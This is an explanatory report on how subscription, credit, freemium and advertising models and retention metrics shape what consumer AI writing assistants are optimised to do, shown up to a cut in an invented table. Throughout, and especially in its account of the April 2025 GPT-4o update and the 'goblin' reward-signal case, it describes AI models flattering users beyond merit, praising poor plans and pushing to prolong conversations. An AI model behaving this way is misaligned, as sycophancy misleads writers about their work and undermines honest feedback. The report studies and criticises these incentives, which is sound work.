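# How Pricing and Engagement Design Shape What Consumer AI Writing Assistants Are Optimised to Do

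## What is a consumer AI writing assistant, and what decides its objectives?

A consumer AI writing assistant is a product that individuals use to draft, edit or judge text. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. Some of these products are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people use for writing and many other tasks. Others are dedicated writing tools. The best known is Grammarly, which became popular as a proofreader that underlines errors and suggests corrections.

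The two kinds of product have grown more alike. *Grammarly Revisited*, Barker's (2025) review for Carleton College, found that Grammarly included a chatbot as well as the old proofreader. It also had a paraphraser, a feature that predicts readers' reactions, and an "AI grader" that predicts the mark a particular instructor would give. Barker reported that Grammarly was drawing more web traffic than Claude at the time.

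The companies behind these products earn money from subscriptions and, in some cases, advertising, and they track which users return. Their commercial aims can affect what the assistant tells a writer only through decisions that people at the company make about the product, and they make such decisions at only a few points.

### How much of the use is writing

The most detailed figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from OpenAI and the National Bureau of Economic Research. The paper draws on about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation by topic, so that no researcher read them. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Total traffic grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period, from 451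 million messages a day to 2.6 billion, so the number of writing requests still rose steeply.

Writing was by far the most common use at work, making up about 40% of messages. About two thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to change or assess text the user supplied, and the largest category was editing or critiquing it. People who use a chatbot for writing are therefore often showing it their own writing, which is when flattery is most tempting and most damaging to the advice.

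Later, less detailed figures from OpenAI show the same pattern. *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT and that writing remains one of the three leading uses. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) shows that creating written and visual materials was still the leading work-related use, though its share was falling. *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, again shows writing coming up more often in work than outside it. All of these counts exclude employer-managed accounts, so they probably understate professional writing.

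### Plans, prices and measures of use

Most writing assistants are freemium, meaning the company offers a free plan and sells paid plans that offer more. Paid tiers are subscription levels that differ in price, model, limits or features. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026) listed three for ChatGPT in January 2026: Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and Pro at $200. Go's usage cap, the limit a plan sets on messages, prompts or words, allowed ten times as many messages as the free plan.

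A company can change a plan's usage caps without changing its price. Plus subscribers may face message caps when demand is high, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus*. In autumn 2026 the company cut the allowance that new subscribers get for $200 a month, and it now sells a plan called Pro 500 with a larger one, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro*. Some products instead use credit pricing, charging by the amount of text the assistant generates or processes. Advertising is another source of income. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI announced tests of adverts on the free and Go plans in the United States, with Plus and Pro staying free of them.

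Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured in messages, minutes or active days. Retention is the share of users who come back, or of subscribers who keep paying, after a given period. A subscriber who pays every month but hardly opens the product counts as retained, with low engagement.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows how one company measures use. A weekly active user is someone who sent a message in the past seven days. "Depth" compares the number of messages a person sent in the last 28 days with the number in their first 28 days, and "breadth" counts the different kinds of task they have tried. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start. OpenAI presents this as people finding more uses for the product, which is plausible, since the range of tasks they had tried also doubled. The message count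 alone would not be enough to show this, because it also rises when a user needs five attempts to get a usable paragraph.

### The four places where a company sets what the assistant does

A user might paste a short story into a writing assistant and ask whether it is good. If the story is competent but dull, with clean sentences, a slack middle and a predictable ending, the assistant could frankly point out the problems with the middle and the ending, or it could flatter the user by calling the story compelling and proposing a few small edits. Which answer the user gets depends on the reward signals in training, the tests the company uses to choose which model to release, the system prompt and the interface around the model.

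A model that has only learned to predict the next word can continue a text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant, so companies train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

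When the scores come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual version, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns from many of these choices to predict which answer people would pick. It then scores the assistant's answers, because people could not read everything the assistant writes in training. OpenAI has also used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary ChatGPT users as a reward signal.

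People do not always prefer the more accurate answer. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. This is one route to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Sycophancy includes both flattery and giving in when a user objects to a correct statement. Anthropic tests for it by checking whether Claude pushes back, holds its position under challenge, speaks frankly and praises ideas in proportion to their merit, as Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. For writing, the most relevant form is praise beyond what the quality of the work and the person's expected ability warrant.

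A company normally combines several reward signals, and the weight on each one matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose, using invented figures, that the frank answer to the short story scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer totals 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training moves the model towards frankness. With equal weights, the totals are 0.65 and 0.75, so training moves the model towards flattery, even if nobody listed flattery as a goal.

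**Release tests.** Training produces candidate models, and the company must choose which to release. OpenAI says it runs each candidate through fixed sets of test questions and safety checks, and has experienced staff talk to it at length. If the candidate looks good, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small, random group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and compares what the two groups do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the model.

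The winner then depends on what the company measures. OpenAI names thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns, but doesn't give the weight of each. If a new version is a little warmer about people's drafts, and users with dull short stories click thumbs-up more often and perhaps come back sooner, the new version wins. Unless another test checks whether its criticism is correct, nothing in the results counts against it. An A/B test does not change any model, but a company that repeatedly picks winners this way will tend to keep whatever traits do well in the comparison.

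The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. Changing it requires no retraining, so a company can do it within hours, as OpenAI did when an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to be sycophantic. Anthropic publishes the main instructions for its consumer apps. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to use a warm tone but to be "still willing to push back and be honest". It also tells Claude not to try to "elicit another turn" from a user who is ready to stop. That would rule out, at least at the end of a conversation, the follow-up teaser, a closing line that hints at withheld information so that the user sends another message. Under these instructions, Claude should tell the writer of the dull story, kindly, that the middle is slack.

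Published prompts are good evidence of what a company asked for, but they are incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and uses unpublished versions in other chats. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, questioned the model and got a description of further instructions for individual features that are not on the public page.

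A prompt also seldom gives the reason for a line. The September 2026 version dropped a rule that Claude should never encourage people to keep talking to it. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suggests that the rule may have made conversations end abruptly or, at worst, hurt retention. Breunig makes clear that these are guesses and wishes for the data behind the change.

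**The interface** is everything around the model, such as message limits, reminder emails, writing scores and upgrade buttons. Some of it is gamification, the use of streaks, badges, scores and rankings in a product that is not a game. The interface can change what a writer gets even when the model's output stays the same. In Grammarly's free version, Barker found more than half of all suggestions locked behind an advert for the paid plan, so a user who pasted in the short story would learn that it had faults but would have to pay to see many of them. On a chatbot's free plan, the same user might get one encouraging answer and then reach the message cap before asking what was wrong with the ending.

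The interface also supplies data to the other three places. The user clicks the thumbs-up button seconds after reading the answer, long before an editor or a reading group has seen the story. A click made out of pleasure at the praise looks the same as one made because the advice was good, so if the company trains its next model on those clicks, the model learns from both.

### Intended, rewarded and accidental behaviour

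If the assistant tells this user that the dull story is compelling, there are three possible explanations. The company may have wanted it to praise the story. The company's measures may have rewarded such praise, whether or not anyone wanted it. Or the model may have learned to give it as a side effect of training for something else.

Intended objectives are the easiest to find because companies write many of them down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants people to be able to see and question how AI treats them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* quotes the company's aim that, when giving feedback, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Excess praise from ChatGPT therefore runs against OpenAI's stated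 intention. But stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), an evaluation of how well models follow their makers' published specifications, describes the remaining gaps as significant. Companies also have intentions that they leave out of such documents. For example, a locked suggestion with an advert on top is almost certainly deliberate.

An assistant's rewarded objective is whatever raises its score in training or in a release test. OpenAI collects thumbs-up clicks to find good answers, but the clicks reward answers that please users, which only partly overlap with good ones. Rewarded objectives are the most likely way for a business model to affect an assistant without anyone planning it, because a company that depends on returning users has reason to measure whether they return.

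OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case of a model acquiring a habit by accident. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI had built a reward signal to encourage a playful style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, that signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without those words. The habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen the personality. OpenAI's explanation is that the model's own outputs, including some with these words, went back into later training data. GPT-5.5 used the words even more, though it never offered the Nerdy personality, because its training had begun before anyone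 found the cause.

The goblins also show that one behaviour can pass through all three categories. OpenAI intended the model to be playful, its training signal rewarded creature metaphors, and the metaphors accidentally spread to everyone else's answers. The same could happen with praise. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that even desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects. A model rewarded for encouraging nervous beginners might use the same tone with a novelist who asked for a hard edit.

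OpenAI identified the faulty signal by comparing outputs from its own training runs, which outsiders cannot see. Someone who has only the assistant's answers can measure how much it overpraises short stories. To attribute that overpraise to the company's pricing, they would also need evidence of what the company measured and how it used the results.

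## What does each way of charging reward a company for?

OpenAI now earns money from ChatGPT through flat monthly fees, upgrades from a free plan, credits and adverts. Each method makes some kinds of use profitable and others costly. Simple arithmetic can mostly show which, but it covers only the incentives, not how anyone at a company responded to them.

### What a subscriber is worth

A company that charges a flat fee cares about a subscriber's lifetime value, the total profit it can expect from that person before they cancel. In its simplest form, the formula is:

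(P − c·m) / (1 − r)

P is the monthly price, c is the company's cost to answer one message, m is the number of messages the subscriber sends in a month, and r is monthly retention. The numerator is one month's profit. The denominator comes from the average number of monthly payments. The subscriber pays in the first month, in the second with probability r, and in the third with probability r², so the average is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). At 90% retention, that is ten payments.

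In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages a month, each of which costs the company one cent to answer. The company makes $17 a month. If monthly retention is 90%, the average subscription lasts 10 months and the company can expect $170 in total. Raising retention to 92% extends the average subscription to 12.5 months and increases the total to $212.50. If retention stays at 90% but the subscriber sends twice as many messages, the monthly profit falls to $14 and the total to $140.

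A company that charges a flat fee therefore makes more money when customers renew and less when they send more messages. Its most profitable customers use the assistant rarely but keep renewing. However, people who use an assistant every day may be less likely to cancel, so the company can still profit from encouraging habitual use. In the example, doubling the messages would pay for itself if it also raised retention from 90% to about 91.8%.

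The formula leaves out the cost of attracting subscribers and uses a constant cancellation rate, although new subscribers often cancel at a higher rate than long-standing ones. Correcting for both would change the totals but not the direction of the incentives.

Flat fees also reward the company for making each answer cheaper, whether through a smaller model, less computation, or shorter replies. If the cost per message in the example falls to half a cent and retention doesn't change, the subscriber's lifetime value rises from $170 to $185. Even if retention drops, the company still gains as long as it stays above about 89.1%. The saving is largest for heavy users. Someone who sends 1,500 messages a month brings in $5 of monthly profit at one cent a message and $12.50 at half a cent.

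To criticise the dull short story from the previous section properly, the assistant has to work out where the middle drags, quote the passages and explain how to fix them, which takes far more text than a warm paragraph of praise. Flat pricing gives the company a small reason to prefer the praise because a shorter reply costs less to generate, although a writer who wanted more would ask again and cancel the saving. This reasoning rests on costs alone and doesn't show that any company has trimmed its feedback to save money.

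Computing costs shaped ChatGPT's plans from the start. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast that OpenAI introduced subscriptions to turn away less serious users when demand kept taking the product down. He arrived at the $20 price with the help of a four-question survey he posted to the company's Discord server. The $200 plan came later, when Plus had so many subscribers that OpenAI could no longer use it to release features too expensive to give everyone.

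### Charging by the message, and charging advertisers

With credits or adverts, the fixed price in the formula is replaced by income that grows with use. The table extends the invented example to a product that charges five cents a message and one that earns two cents a message from adverts. Each message still costs the company one cent.

| Way of charging | Monthly profit from one user | 300 messages | 600 messages |
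|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $20 | price − cost × messages | $17 | $14 |
| Credits at 5 cents a message | (credit price − cost) × messages | $12 | $24 |
| Adverts worth 2 cents a message | (advert income − cost) × messages | $3 | $6 |
| Free plan without adverts | − cost × messages | −$3 | −$6 |

Under credit pricing, a writer who needs five attempts to get a usable paragraph pays five times. The company would earn less from that writer this month if its assistant got the paragraph right the first time. But the writer can see the balance falling and may leave a tool that wastes it. Many companies also sell credits in monthly bundles that expire. These companies have already been paid, so they profit when people leave credits unused, much as they would with a flat fee.

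Some subscriptions combine a flat fee with credits. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI corrected a billing error that had deducted too little from subscribers' allowances when they used its newest models. The company told subscribers they would reach their limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster on GPT-6.2 Sol. People who rely on those models may need to buy credits or move to a higher plan. OpenAI spends money on each message a subscriber sends within the limit, but can earn more once the subscriber goes past it.

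Advertising rewards volume only if a message earns more than it costs, which depends on what advertisers pay for. Every extra message is another chance to show an advert if they pay per view, but the subject of the conversation matters more than its length if they pay for clicks or sales. Axios (2026) reports that most ChatGPT campaigns include cost-per-click bidding and bidding aimed at outcomes. Revising a short story offers few openings to sell anything, while a cover letter might lead to an advert for a recruitment site. A company could lose money on every extra message about the story, as it does under a flat fee. It would still want the writer to come back, since their next request might be for help choosing a laptop.

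### Freemium and the visible gap

In the example, a user on a free plan without adverts costs the company $3 a month until they upgrade. If each upgrade is worth $170, about 1.8% of these users would have to upgrade every month to cover that cost. That is a high rate, given how few people pay. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that more than 98% of ChatGPT's users were on the free plan.

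People are more likely to upgrade if they can see what they are missing. The locked suggestions that Barker found in Grammarly's free version work this way. If Grammarly had instead run a weaker check on free accounts, many writers would have thought their text was fine and seen no reason to pay. Freemium therefore rewards a company for showing people that it is withholding something.

Users notice the gap between the free and paid plans when a cap on prompts interrupts their work. A student who reaches the cap after having three of five paragraphs rewritten has an essay in two styles and a strong reason to upgrade that evening. The cap also limits what the company spends on free users, so the company benefits even if the student doesn't upgrade.

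Freemium could make one writing tool too critical and another too kind, depending on which part of the service the company charges for. A company that charges users to see a proofreader's suggestions gains when the tool finds more faults, so it has a reason to let the tool flag sentences that were fine. A company that gives away a chatbot's first few answers gains when those answers make a good impression, which may favour praise. Counting Grammarly's locked suggestions cannot show whether the tool has become too critical, because some of those suggestions may be worth paying for.

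A company also has to keep its cheaper plan clearly worse than its expensive one, or the cheaper plan will tempt subscribers to move down. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla tested this in four experiments with 1,063 participants, drawing on the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose the middle option between two extremes. When they added a single plan with adverts between a limited free plan and an expensive one without adverts, free users moved up to it but paying subscribers moved down. When they offered two plans with adverts, free users still moved up, but subscribers tended to keep their plan.

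ChatGPT's plans now look similar to that second menu, since both the free plan and Go carry adverts. But the experiments measured preferences and intentions, and people may behave differently when they have to pay.

### How fast advertising has grown in ChatGPT

OpenAI was somewhat hesitant about advertising. According to the Verge article *The head of ChatGPT won't rule out adding ads*, in August 2025 Turley did not rule out ads but suggested that ChatGPT might not be "an ads-y product" because it was so accountable to its users' goals. He also stressed how fast subscriptions were growing. OpenAI announced ad tests in January 2026 and began them in February.

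Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch* reports that adverts appear below ChatGPT's answers, labelled as sponsored, and that OpenAI says they do not influence the answers. Within two months, more than 600 advertisers had joined, and the business's recent revenue, scaled up to twelve months, had passed $100 million. In May, OpenAI let advertisers buy space themselves through an online tool.

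By 31 August the run rate had reached $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company was then opening direct sales to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. The latest figures come from OpenAI's chief financial officer, who put the run rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is the safer guide because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

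These sums are large for a business less than a year old, but they are only about 4% to 6% of OpenAI's total revenue. That revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by Ammon News.

OpenAI's advertising revenue is also growing more slowly than the company planned. In April it expected $2.5 billion from adverts in 2026, The Daily Upside reports. Even at the Cyber Monday pace, adverts would bring in only $1 billion from September to December, and the pace before then was at most $1 billion a year. Falling short of the target gives OpenAI a reason to show more adverts or put them in more places. It has promised always to offer a plan without adverts but has left open the possibility of putting them on other paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

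### Why people who see no adverts may pay for them

Advertising can change what subscribers get even if they never see an advert. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, October 2026) explains how, using an economic model of sets of plans like ChatGPT's, where a free user could avoid adverts by upgrading or by accepting fewer messages a day.

In the model, a single company with no competitors chooses the answer quality, amount of advertising and price for each plan. Quality stands for anything that takes computing power, such as a stronger model or a higher usage cap, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Users differ only in how much they value quality. The company knows how these valuations are distributed but not what any individual's is, so it has to design plans that lead users to sort themselves by the plan they choose.

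A user's benefit from a plan is:

θ · q · (1 − δα) − price

Here θ is how much the user values quality, from 0 to 1, and q is the quality the company supplies. α is the amount of advertising, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and δ is the share of quality lost at the maximum. Ji and colleagues give two reasons why adverts would reduce quality. Sponsorship may bias recommendations, or make people trust unbiased ones less. Users may also tell the assistant less about themselves. A novelist who stops pasting in unpublished chapters, for example, gets worse advice on them. In a survey they cite, 27% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said adverts would make them less willing to use personalisation.

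The last assumption is that better answers make adverts more valuable, because a better model can more accurately predict what the user might buy. The strength of this effect is λ. Google and Microsoft both describe using the content of AI conversations to place adverts, which makes the assumption reasonable, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured λ.

The company cannot improve a cheap plan without making it more tempting to people on dearer plans, whom it must then charge less to keep. Once that loss is counted, quality for a user with valuation θ is worth only 2θ − 1 to the company. If the company sells subscriptions and no adverts, it supplies exactly that much quality, and anyone with a valuation below one half gets nothing useful. If it also sells adverts, the best quality for a plan that offers useful service becomes:

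(2θ − 1)(1 − δα) + λα

Adverts raise quality through the second term, because better answers sell more advertising. When θ is above one half, they also lower quality through the first term, because users will pay less for an improvement that adverts partly spoil. For people who place a low value on the service, the gain outweighs the loss, and adverts fund a service they would not otherwise get. The loss is larger for people with middling valuations, so the company invests less in their plans than it would without adverts.

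In one example that the researchers plot, the maximum amount of advertising destroys 60% of quality (δ = 0.6), λ is 0.2, and the advertising income that does not depend on quality is 0.15. The company's best menu then has no useful service for people with valuations below 0.25, the maximum amount of advertising from there to about 0.67, some advertising up to about 0.85, and no advertising above that. A user with a valuation of 0.75 would have had a quality of 0.50 under subscriptions alone. With adverts, the company supplies only 0.43, and the adverts reduce the quality the user experiences to about 0.24.

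Someone with a valuation of 0.9 subscribes to a plan without adverts. They get a quality of 0.80 in both cases, but their price rises from 0.56 to about 0.60 in the model's units. The option of switching to a cheaper plan had held the price down. That option is now worse, so the company can charge more for the same service. People with valuations between 0.25 and 0.67 gain, and everyone above that range loses.

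The model also predicts that if advertisers start to pay more for each view, the price of plans with some adverts will fall and the price of plans without them will rise. A test would have to separate this effect from changes in computing costs and from competition, which the main model leaves out. ChatGPT's prices are consistent with the theory, but Ji and colleagues do not treat them as evidence for it.

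A ban on adverts would not necessarily help users, because the company would lose the income that makes it worth serving people who pay little. But with no limit, adverts can ruin the cheaper plans. The researchers calculated the total benefit to users, minus what they paid, in an example where the maximum amount of advertising destroys 90% of quality. It was 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.049 with adverts capped at 78% of the maximum. The cap made some of the cheaper plans good enough to use, so the company had to offer its top subscribers a better deal to keep them.

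This result depends on the numbers used in the model. Whenever some people are getting no useful service, as in the earlier example, introducing a loose cap makes users worse off in total, because it takes service away from those who had only just gained it. In the model, a moderate cap can be best, but nobody yet has the data to say whether it would be best for ChatGPT.

The model is also hard to apply to writing because its users can always tell good answers from bad ones. If a writer enjoys undeserved praise and would pay for more of it, that praise counts as quality in the model. We can therefore learn something from it about who gets a capable assistant, but very little about who gets an honest one.

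### When it pays to leave the advert out

Adverts may also reduce the number of users who later subscribe. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, March 2026) examines this effect. In its model, each time a free user asks something, the company chooses between an answer with an advert and one without, and the user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere. An answer with an advert earns money at once if the user reads it, but repeated adverts make people more likely to leave for good. An answer without one earns nothing at the time but adds to the user's good experience of the product, which makes them more likely to stay and, past a certain point, to subscribe.

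The company does best if it shows an advert only when the advert would earn more immediately than leaving it out is worth in the long term. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an answer without an advert raises the chance of a $170 subscription by 0.02 percentage points, which is worth 3.4 cents. The company should leave out an advert that would earn two cents and show one that would earn five. A request to compare grammar checkers would probably get an advert, and a request to tighten a poem probably wouldn't.

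A company has more reason to show adverts when they bring in more income or when users hardly mind them. It has less reason when subscriptions are more valuable or when competition makes it easier for annoyed users to leave. When Zhang and colleagues simulated such markets, policies with many adverts earned more at first but lost users and slowed the growth of subscriptions. Switching to fewer adverts later did not fully reverse these effects.

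This result is fairly hopeful for users because it gives a company selfish reasons for restraint. But the main model assumes that subscribers never leave, so the company has no need to please them once they subscribe. It also counts every advert-free answer a free user reads as a good experience, whether or not the answer is correct. If flattery keeps free users reading, then under this model it would benefit the company by moving them closer to a subscription.

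### Does a subscription remove the reason to flatter?

In the same *Lenny's Podcast* interview, Turley argued for subscriptions. He said that OpenAI did not care how much time people spent in ChatGPT. It aimed to solve their problems so that they would subscribe, and there was "no incentive to keep you in the product for long". Rachitsky notes in *Inside ChatGPT* that he and Turley recorded the interview the day before GPT-5 launched, about six months before ChatGPT had adverts.

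Turley returned to the subject when the host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked about the sycophantic update of April 2025. He answered that OpenAI had a business model that "does not incentivize maximizing engagement or time spent", and that heavy praise often fails to serve a user's goals. He quoted the saying "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome", and argued that, given OpenAI's incentives, the flattery was a bug and not intended. He did not quite say that subscriptions remove the reason to flatter, but people who defend subscriptions on these grounds rely on that claim.

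The lifetime-value formula supports what Turley said about time, because with a flat fee and steady retention, a longer conversation costs the company money. The formula does not support the further step, because it also makes renewal very valuable, and people renew products they like. In the invented example, a change in tone that raised retention by two percentage points would be worth $42.50 per subscriber. The company would earn that money whether people stayed because their writing had improved or because the assistant kept telling them it had.

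Turley called retention "the thing we look at", and in another interview, on BG2Pod, he said he would give all the weight to keeping users over the long term. He also told Rachitsky that perhaps a third of ChatGPT's improvement in retention came from work on the model itself, including its personality. Better answers may account for most of that third, but his estimate still suggests that the way ChatGPT talks to people affects whether they come back, which would have to be true for flattery to be profitable.

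Turley's argument is stronger over a longer period. He spoke of people still using ChatGPT after three months, and false praise may wear off by then, depending on whether the writer finds out it was false. Someone who sends out a bad cover letter that the assistant praised may get several rejections within weeks and may blame the assistant. Someone writing a novel for pleasure may never show it to an editor, and could happily renew for years because of praise that nobody has tested. Subscriptions discourage flattery most reliably when writers soon get outside feedback, but much writing never gets any.

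The April 2025 update is evidence against the stronger claim. ChatGPT became sycophantic when it had no adverts, so a company can produce a flattering assistant without advertising income. The wish for renewals may not have been the cause, since training on users' approval could have the same effect at a company that charged nothing. Turley's description is also out of date. OpenAI still says that it does not optimise for time spent, but the free and Go plans now earn money from adverts, and some of that money depends on how often people use those plans.

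Anthropic makes the opposite choice from OpenAI and keeps adverts out of Claude. It argues that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, adverts create an incentive to look for something to sell as well as for the cause. It also argues that even adverts kept separate from the answers reward a company for how long people spend with the assistant and how often they return, when the most useful exchange might be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives have tended to grow once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

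The argument about time is sound for adverts paid for by the view, but weaker for those paid for by the sale. The argument about return visits also applies to Anthropic, which depends on paid subscriptions and business contracts and so needs customers to come back. Anthropic goes too far in saying that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", because a subscription business also has reasons to save on computing and to be liked. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it competes with a company that sells adverts. It says it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the policy.

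LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues in *Are you the customer, or the product?* that someone can pay every month and "still be the product", because companies use subscribers' reactions to train their models. LawZero names neither company, but its general argument is an objection to both of theirs. Its example is a user who wants to quit a job to trade shares after three profitable months. The assistant could ask friendly questions and offer a daily check-in, praise the user's talent, or point out that three months is too short to tell skill from luck. LawZero argues that training favours the first two replies because it is easy to record whether a user seemed pleased or came back the next day, and hard to check whether the advice was right.

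LawZero is right that a subscription does not by itself change what a company measures. Its evidence that subscribers are actually steered is weaker. It cites the 2025 rollback and a study of apps that used guilt or exaggerated affection to stop people from leaving, but neither compares paying and non-paying users. Its claim that these habits "are not accidents" is also too strong, because a training signal can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

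The model a subscriber gets may also depend on how the company makes money from other users. If subscribers and people on a free plan with adverts use the same model, and the company trains it on reactions from both groups, a subscriber who pays $20 a month avoids the adverts but still uses a model shaped partly by free users.

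## How does the wish for returning users reach the assistant's answers?

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update in April 2025, withdrew it within days, and explained what happened in two public statements. The *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI's statements and the article agree on the main events, but only the employees said that the new version brought people back more often.

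### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says its engineers worked on several improvements separately, including better use of feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial alone, so they combined them in one model. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal reduces the relative influence of the existing ones even if nobody changes them, but OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

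According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure. The employees said that, to choose which version of GPT-4o to release, engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests on those. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

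HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH felt off to them because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which they recognised as sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. The company says some expert testers found the model slightly off but were more worried about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew.

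OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good test scores and happy users against a few people's unease. They released the update, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When someone proposed selling poop, ChatGPT called part of the plan "pure genius" (Willison, 2025). Anyone who pasted in a real business plan that weekend would have struggled to learn anything from such praise.

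Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. The old prompt had included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". Willison chose to believe that removing this line was part of the fix, but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was somewhat sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that the last couple of updates were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because that would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

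In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. According to the newspaper, the teams in the internal inquiry similarly found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper said that the company trained the model on return visits. If the four employees are right, retention mattered later, when the company picked HH over the other candidates.

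This diagnosis is plausible. Retraining the same model without the thumbs signal would settle it, but OpenAI has not published such an experiment. The remedy also works only if people tire of false praise, and those whose writing never reaches an outside reader may not.

### Code Orange

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold. That October, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

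This is consistent with Turley's earlier claim that OpenAI had no reason to keep people in the product for long, since someone who asks one question counts as a daily user just as someone who chats all evening does. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended tracking return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But the memo shows that OpenAI had a numerical target for daily users at a time when its head of product thought a less flattering model was failing to attract them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone changed ChatGPT's answers to meet the target.

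### Choosing between versions is also optimisation

A company can optimise an assistant for retention by making several versions and keeping the one that people return to most, even if it never uses retention in training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a version's return score is H + 0.8F, where H is how helpful it is and F is how much it flatters. The company tests three candidates:

| Candidate | Helpfulness (H) | Flattery (F) | Return score (H + 0.8F) |
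|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5.8 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7.2 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |

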